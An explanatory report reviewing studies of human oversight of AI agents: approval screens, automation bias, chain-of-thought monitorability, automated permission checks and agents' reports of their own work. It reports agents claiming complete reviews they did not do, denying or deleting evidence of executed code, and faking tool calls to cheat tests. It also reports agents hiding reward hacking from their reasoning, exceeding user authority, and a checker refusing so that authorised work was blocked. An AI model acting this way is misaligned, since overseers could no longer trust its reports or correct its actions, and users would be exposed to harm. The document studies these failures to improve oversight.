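Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, made sure that people had looked at the evidence by excluding data from those who had not. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article. Another saw three passages that a search program had picked, and a third saw an explanation from a language model with instructions to justify the answer. The averages they report imply roughly these rates:

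| Support | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 91% | 46 s |
| Three passages | 19% | 84% | 33 s |
| AI explanation | 60% | 98% | 25 s |

People with the explanation were the fastest, and their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than that of people with the full article (81% against 86%). But they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. This difference was hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right.

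Sensitivity (*d′*) was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanation had little effect on how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. It mainly made them more willing to accept both. The fraud warning had the opposite effect on the clerk, who became more suspicious but was also no better informed.

For some wrong answers, the model wrote that the answer was incorrect, contrary to its instructions. The explanation might have done more damage if the model had always followed them. The participants had read that "a different AI" would check each answer, so the result is a warning for companies that show approvers a second AI's opinion of the first one's work.

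Passages have a weakness too, because they can leave out what matters. When an answer drew on several parts of the article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. An evidence packet has the same weakness if its first screen shows only a few chosen records.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

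Among physicians who were right when the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they judged that no source supported the AI, compared with 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The apparent support may have persuaded some to switch, but physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may also have read the sources more generously. The study cannot separate these explanations because supportive sources were not assigned at random.

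An AI's answer can be wrong even when physicians judge that its source supports it. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. The reported percentages imply that a majority found a supporting source for 143 of the AI's 168 right answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. Missing support was therefore 3.6 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. It is useful evidence of an error, but much weaker than the missing call-back in the payment example, which had a likelihood ratio of 18.

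In other studies, researchers made the AI wrong on purpose. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. An approver who has watched an agent work well for weeks is in a similar position.

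*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 healthcare professionals, who were helped greatly by correct advice but were less accurate with wrong advice than they were alone. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is consistent with the maze experiments.

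*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But this does not show whether they would have caught an error.

### Making people think first

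If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think before they answer. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also includes asking people to say why they accept or reject a suggestion.

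In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people saw its suggestion only if they asked for it. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

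The table shows how people did at identifying the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| Design | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forced thinking (all three designs) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance. Accuracy over all questions, including those where the AI was right, was about the same with forced thinking (33%) as without it (35%). Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forced thinking also made people follow correct advice less often.

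The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over waiting. The dermatology study suggests that judging first is not enough. Every physician committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet they still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

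People rated the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5) than designs that showed the advice at once (2.64). Across all the designs, the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be chance.

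Later work is just as mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing designs made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which withholding the AI's direct answer reduced overreliance. Withholding the answer often slowed people down and did not reliably make them better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

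If the clerk who has 40 payments to clear in an hour had to wait 30 seconds before each one, the waits would take 20 minutes of that hour. Imposing the wait only on payments with no call-back on record, which are 67 of every 1,000 requests, would cut the total wait per 1,000 requests from more than eight hours to about 34 minutes. A rule that she must type a reason could be limited in the same way, since she might paste the same sentence each time if it applied to every payment.

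### From answers to actions

Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when people use AI to automate tasks. One difference is that an action, unlike an answer, can be wrong even if everything the agent says about it is true. The agent is right that invoice 4471 matches its purchase order and that paying it today would avoid a late fee. Links to the purchase order and the contract would confirm both claims. They might also reassure the clerk, as supportive sources seem to have reassured the physicians, even if the new account belonged to a fraudster.

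A study participant can answer a question about a maze or a meal before seeing the AI's answer, but an approver has nothing to judge until she sees the proposed action. The software could instead hide the agent's rationale until she has compared the action with her instructions. It could also ask her which account the company normally uses for Halden Pumps before it displays the new one. She would look up the account ending 3318 and then see a payment to one ending 7702. Buçinca and colleagues did not test either design, and both would need a trial with real approvers.

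Refusing is in one way easier for an approver than for a participant in an experiment, who must replace a rejected AI answer with a better one. Bansal and colleagues found that this was hard. When their AI's confidence was low, one version also gave reasons for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because they doubted its answer without knowing the right one. A clerk can stop a suspicious payment without knowing the supplier's true account number. But her refusal may delay payment to a genuine supplier, while a participant who wrongly rejects good advice loses at most a small bonus.

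Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most offices, as they were in the tests of approval screens. The AI was wrong 16% of the time on Bansal and colleagues' reviews, 20% in the mazes, 25% with the meals and 50% in the study of sources, compared with 2% in the payment example. A clerk may therefore open sources even less often than the participants did.

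## Tests of whether an AI's account of its own work is accurate

The clerk has to check the agent's work, but the agent writes the rationale she reads in the packet. That rationale can mislead her about why the agent chose an action or what it did beforehand. Researchers test stated reasons by changing what a model reads and checking whether its explanation mentions the change. They test reports of work by comparing them with a log.

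### The hint test

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Since they cannot easily observe that process, they test faithfulness indirectly. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with a clue added, such as a leaked answer or a remark that the user favours one option. If the model switches to the answer in the clue, the clue probably caused the switch. The researchers then count how often the chain of thought mentions the clue's influence.

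Suppose an agent recommends holding a payment, but recommends releasing it once the file contains a note from the finance director saying "I'm sure this one is fine". If the agent's rationale mentions only the matching purchase order, the clerk won't learn from it that the note changed the recommendation.

A model's explanation can leave out what drove its answer, a finding that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. It also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the only clues tested were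 opinions attributed to the user.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard test questions, without artificially planted clues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and constructs a different argument for each.

How much a reader can detect depends on the task. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) reports hint tests on mathematics and general questions. Success at detecting reliance on a hint depended partly on whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it. The working behind a wrong sum must contain a faulty step, but a case for paying invoice 4471 can be plausible no matter who owns the account.

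The agent usually writes the rationale on an approval screen for the approver, separately from its chain of thought. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that internal reasoning can be more faithful than visible output, so the rationale may be less faithful than the chain of thought.

### Reasoning that reveals less

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that monitoring reasoning would become harder as models grow more intelligent. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting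 text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, could increase its control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour.

The system card for the company's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought already contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a wider trend, in which several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

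Training can directly make a model's reasoning a less accurate account of its work if the reasoning affects the reward. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run outside any released product. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, and signs of hacking in the solutions became more common. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

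The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning. This training substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of models they had not degraded on three benchmarks. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. An approver still cannot tell from a rationale whether the model that wrote it had such training.

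### Claims of work that the log does not show

It is easier to establish whether an agent opened a file than why it made a choice. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit in each model's context window, and the researchers prompted the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. They also planted defects to see whether the agents reported them.

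| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they hid or denied the gap. The rate of hiding or denial ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

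On these jobs, an approver who read "I reviewed every file" could at best lower their estimate of the chance that the review was incomplete from 68% to 53%. Even if every agent that had read from all the files made that claim, 409 of the 775 agents making it would have skipped something.

Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to strain an agent's thoroughness because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore do not apply to agent work in general. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Agents completed more reviews when they were required to delegate to subagents, which are other agents working under them. When reviews were still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

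False claims are also common in ordinary programming. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports from developers' recorded sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also found that, of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved.

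Agents that gave inaccurate reports had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place and the requested change was still missing. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the previous version. A third tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

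*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work its report covers, using 5,851 sessions from the same public collection. Reports referred to about one action in 11. Any summary has to omit most of the steps, but the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so an approver can't use a report's coverage to identify those sessions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Such a report may falsely reassure an approver who remembers agreeing to the plan.

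Agents can also leave dangers they noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used planted files with the same names as software modules, so that the computer would run the planted code instead. That code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. In two other trials, an agent deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run, and only a separate log of the file system preserved the evidence.

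### Misleading without a false sentence

A report can mislead even if each sentence in it is accurate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's method produced no improvement.

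Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" about the mechanisms' novelty.

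If an agent runs a test ten times and reports only the run that passed, checking each sentence of its report against a record of its work would not expose the omission. An approver would also need the number of attempts and the results of those that failed.

### Rewards for a convincing report

One explanation for such reports is that training rewards them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. If the raters cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct, the model can raise its ratings by making wrong answers more convincing.

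Human approval was a poor guide to correctness in experiments by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models with a reward given only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. These models were correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves as unsure.

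Developers have since seen similar effects in products. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 94% of them.

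Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards for apparent success cause overclaiming, and they offer another explanation. The training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, in which case training would not have taught them to distinguish finishing a job from reporting it finished. The two would differ only on longer or more tedious jobs. Under either explanation, graders need to see evidence of the work as well as the report.

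A company that trains its own agent on approvers' decisions could create the same problem. If every "yes" counts as success, training rewards rationales that win approval, whether or not the action is right. Training on the later outcome, such as whether the supplier received the money, would weaken that incentive, although fraud can take weeks to surface.

Even the log may need protection. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Agents that expected the grader to read their transcripts had experimented with tampering. A recorder that copies whatever the agent writes about its tool calls could record fake calls as real.

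### A second model as checker

A clerk cannot compare every report with a long log, but another model can. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the log of the preceding work. In the simple version, they asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the detailed version, which they call FaithDetector, the model identifies the checkable claims and looks for specific kinds of discrepancy, such as a result that belongs to an earlier version of the software. Their reported rates imply these counts:

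| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 289 of 484 (59.7%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87.0%) | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) |

FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims than the simple version and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this claim and the simple version did not. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed.

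FaithDetector was about 39 times as likely to flag an unfaithful claim as a faithful one. By that measure, its alarm is stronger evidence of a false report than a missing call-back is of fraud in the payment example, where the ratio was 18. But Yang and colleagues warn that the human labels may share the detector's errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a less encouraging result with an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person judged unsupported by the log, and had rejected seven of the 36 judged supported. They had chosen the sample to cover each type of verdict, so these are not its error rates in ordinary use. They considered the model too lenient for this measurement and drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

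About 83% of the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied came from Claude Code, so the checker often judged an agent from its own model family. They cite evidence that AI judges favour their own outputs, but they did not compare checkers from different developers, so their result cannot show how much of the leniency came from a blind spot the checker shared with the agent.

A checker can miss an agent's error when both rely on the same false information, even if different developers built them. For example, FaithDetector would probably accept the claim that the account number for invoice 4471 matches the supplier's record, even if the number and the record both came from a fraudster's letter. If an agent and a checker each miss one fraud in ten, both will miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one in ten if the same false information always misleads them both.

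A checker can also be persuasive when it is wrong, as the second AI was in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. That AI was told to justify each answer, and a critic told to find faults might have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues did not test whether FaithDetector's alarms improve human decisions. They recommend using it to direct reviewers to evidence and leaving the decision to the reviewer. An approval screen should therefore show the conflicting record beside each alarm, and it should not show a green tick when there is no alarm.

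### What may come from the agent

In the packet for invoice 4471, the agent supplies only its rationale and assumptions, and it could usefully add its doubts. Every action or check reported in the rationale needs a record beside it from a log or source system that the agent cannot edit.

Yang and colleagues propose questions for each common kind of false claim. Applied to payments, they lead to checks like these:

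| The agent's claim | What could be wrong | Record to show beside it |
|---|---|---|
| "All the required call-backs are complete." | It made some of them | The list of required calls and the log of calls made |
| "The call log shows no problems." | The search returned nothing | The search and its exact result |
| "The supplier confirmed the account." | The call concerned the old account | The date of the call, the number dialled and the account confirmed |
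| "The last transfer failed because the bank was offline." | The agent guessed the cause | The bank's error message |

Yang and colleagues also suggest that an agent state what it established, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked. For invoice 4471, it could write, "I searched the call log for 4 to 10 March and found no call to the supplier. I have not confirmed who owns the new account." The clerk can check the first sentence against the log, and she knows from the second that someone still needs to confirm who owns the account. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions.

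Software could also search the trace for warnings the agent wrote before its request and place them beside the rationale. In the trials with planted code, agents expressed awareness of a risk more than three times as often as they mentioned the security issue in the final report. If the agent recorded a doubt and then left it out of its request, the clerk has a good reason to hold the payment. Finding no warnings would prove little, especially if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

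## Approval in deployed products: what screens show and what people do

Commercial agents rarely show an approver anything like the packet for invoice 4471. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, studied the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask a person to approve actions while the agent runs, and their screens differ greatly:

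| What the approver sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| Little more than "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The text of the command | Claude Code's usual prompt |
| The command and why it may be risky | Gemini CLI when it asks for wider permissions, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| The old and new text of a file | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code reviews |
| An outline of the plan | Devin |
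| A summary that opens into details | Cursor's administrator settings, GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

Products show the most information for the requests users see least often. The most common request is to run a command, and it usually shows only the command. Wang and colleagues' coding scheme has no category for the records behind an agent's reasons or for missing evidence.

Developers have put more effort into asking for approval less often. Their most common method is an "always allow" button, which authorises every later action of the same kind. No evidence packet can show the approver those actions, because they do not exist yet. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let users narrow these permissions afterwards, and none that showed how much the permissions had expanded during a session. Another method is a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where commands run without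 a prompt. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

Documentation does not always match what a product does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, but the user had no way to know which actions she would be asked to approve. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve any in advance, while its agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled and opened Gmail freely.

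These trials show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often, and the products have changed since. The largest change is that Anthropic has made an automated check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this applies to new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan.

### Commands without their effects

An approval prompt can show the exact command without making its effects clear to the approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 31 of them, one cause was a prompt that did not explain what would happen to the user's files.

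One of their examples comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that tests whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result, along with an option to skip future prompts for that editing command. The prompt could have described the effect, one changed word in one file, in a single line.

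A short command can hide harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks to build a program that has a malicious component. During the build, the component reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The user sees the same ordinary build command whether or not the component is malicious.

In 80 of the reports, including some of the 31 with uninformative prompts, the user had allowed actions to run without an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues say these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked and because 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

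Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent act first on a provisional copy. Their system, YoloFS, holds every file change until the user commits it, so the user reviews what the commands did instead of guessing what they will do. It still requires the user's approval before the agent reads something sensitive, because nobody can undo a leak. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, leaving the user to reject them.

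An accounts department could use the same idea for edits to the supplier record, but not for the transfer itself, because that happens at the bank, outside any provisional copy.

### What users of Claude Code do

Claude Code's prompts are the best documented because Anthropic publishes figures on how users answer them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and by August 2026 the company reported 97%. As of June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

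Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise some dialogs more than others. The rejections show that users don't approve everything Claude proposes, but a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has just thought of an extra requirement. Without knowing which plans were bad, nobody can calculate how often users approve bad plans or reject sound ones. Timing could also matter, since a plan arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, and a command prompt interrupts her later.

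The trial with 1,053 paid testers comes closer to measuring judgment, because the researchers had planted one clearly dangerous command in each session. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts imply the rest of this table:

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
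| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

In this trial, having people review whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The gain would have been small because testers blocked only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it also blocked.

### How far the trial's result reaches

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. For an obviously dangerous command shown as plain text during routine work, the gap between 800 and 6 is far too large to be chance. The result is much less certain for human approval in general.

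The testers had little to lose because they worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code in it. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Real users' 97% approval rate suggests that they don't read much more carefully, but nobody knows how many of the commands they approved were dangerous.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, they refused dangerous commands about 11 percentage points more often than ordinary ones overall. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands, so the gap would be about 2 points, which is close to rubber-stamping.

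The decline from 17% to 5% might have a cause other than habituation and tiredness. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may be over-represented among those who had seen 50 prompts. Comparing early and late prompts from the same people would remove this problem, but that isn't possible here because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

The trial's most important limit for the design of approval screens is that every tester saw the same kind of prompt, so it cannot separate people who never read the command from people who read it but didn't understand what it would do. A consequence statement would help only the second group. In the four-screen experiment, volunteers with bare prompts refused 45% of bad requests, but they made only 12 decisions each and half the requests were bad. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, though together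 they suggest that people approve many bad requests because such requests are rare and the prompts are repetitive.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

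Users chose their own mode, so the difference may come from the kind of work they did in each. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions personally for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work in manual sessions, which would raise the manual figure even if people and software were equally good at stopping harm.

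The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented rates, that the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

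The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its product is more useful when it runs for hours without stopping. It reports that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more sets of code changes. The software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

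The figures above all come from Claude Code. Since late October 2026, Anthropic has been extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps, where people do office work as well as programming.

### What the automated check sees, and what it misses

Auto mode allows some actions without review, including edits to files inside the project. For the rest, a language model decides, and it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The model was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also saw those explanations and the results of earlier tool calls. In several experiments, people accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, so the model may have the same weakness.

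Anthropic tested the original version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

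Independent tests on deliberately ambiguous tasks found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Many of these were file edits that its model never reviewed, but the model also missed 70.3% of such actions that it did review.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checks in newer products on the same tasks. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

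The main cause was missing information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying that it may delete only her own. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could touch and where, and submitted the same actions again:

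| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% before, 8% after | 42% before, 2% after |
| Codex | 92% before, 20–26% after | 10% before, 3% after |
| Qwen Code | 80% before, 20% after | 29% before, 2% after |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checks had become better informed, not just stricter. Using a stronger model did not reduce both. When the researchers put Claude Opus 5.5 into Claude Code's check, misses fell to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage of review and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the check blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

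Some checks also needed the records behind the action. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, the models approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rule but not the search results, and 4% when they had both.

Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, unlike most real instructions. The tasks also contained no attackers. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the check,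 which had little left to stop.

### Approval outside software work

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount.

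Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, and the descriptions were easy to understand.

For a second group, an automated check settled routine actions and sent ten actions to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions. They saw the same description as everyone else, which didn't explain why an action exceeded the task. When software passes a suspicious action to a person, it should therefore show the instruction the action may break.

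A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. In 114 of 140 cases people chose "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, and they approved 67% of the overreach actions those prompts showed. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who participated.

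Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% for people who decided on each action individually, 40% with the automated check and 61% with standing rules.

### Should people go on approving each action?

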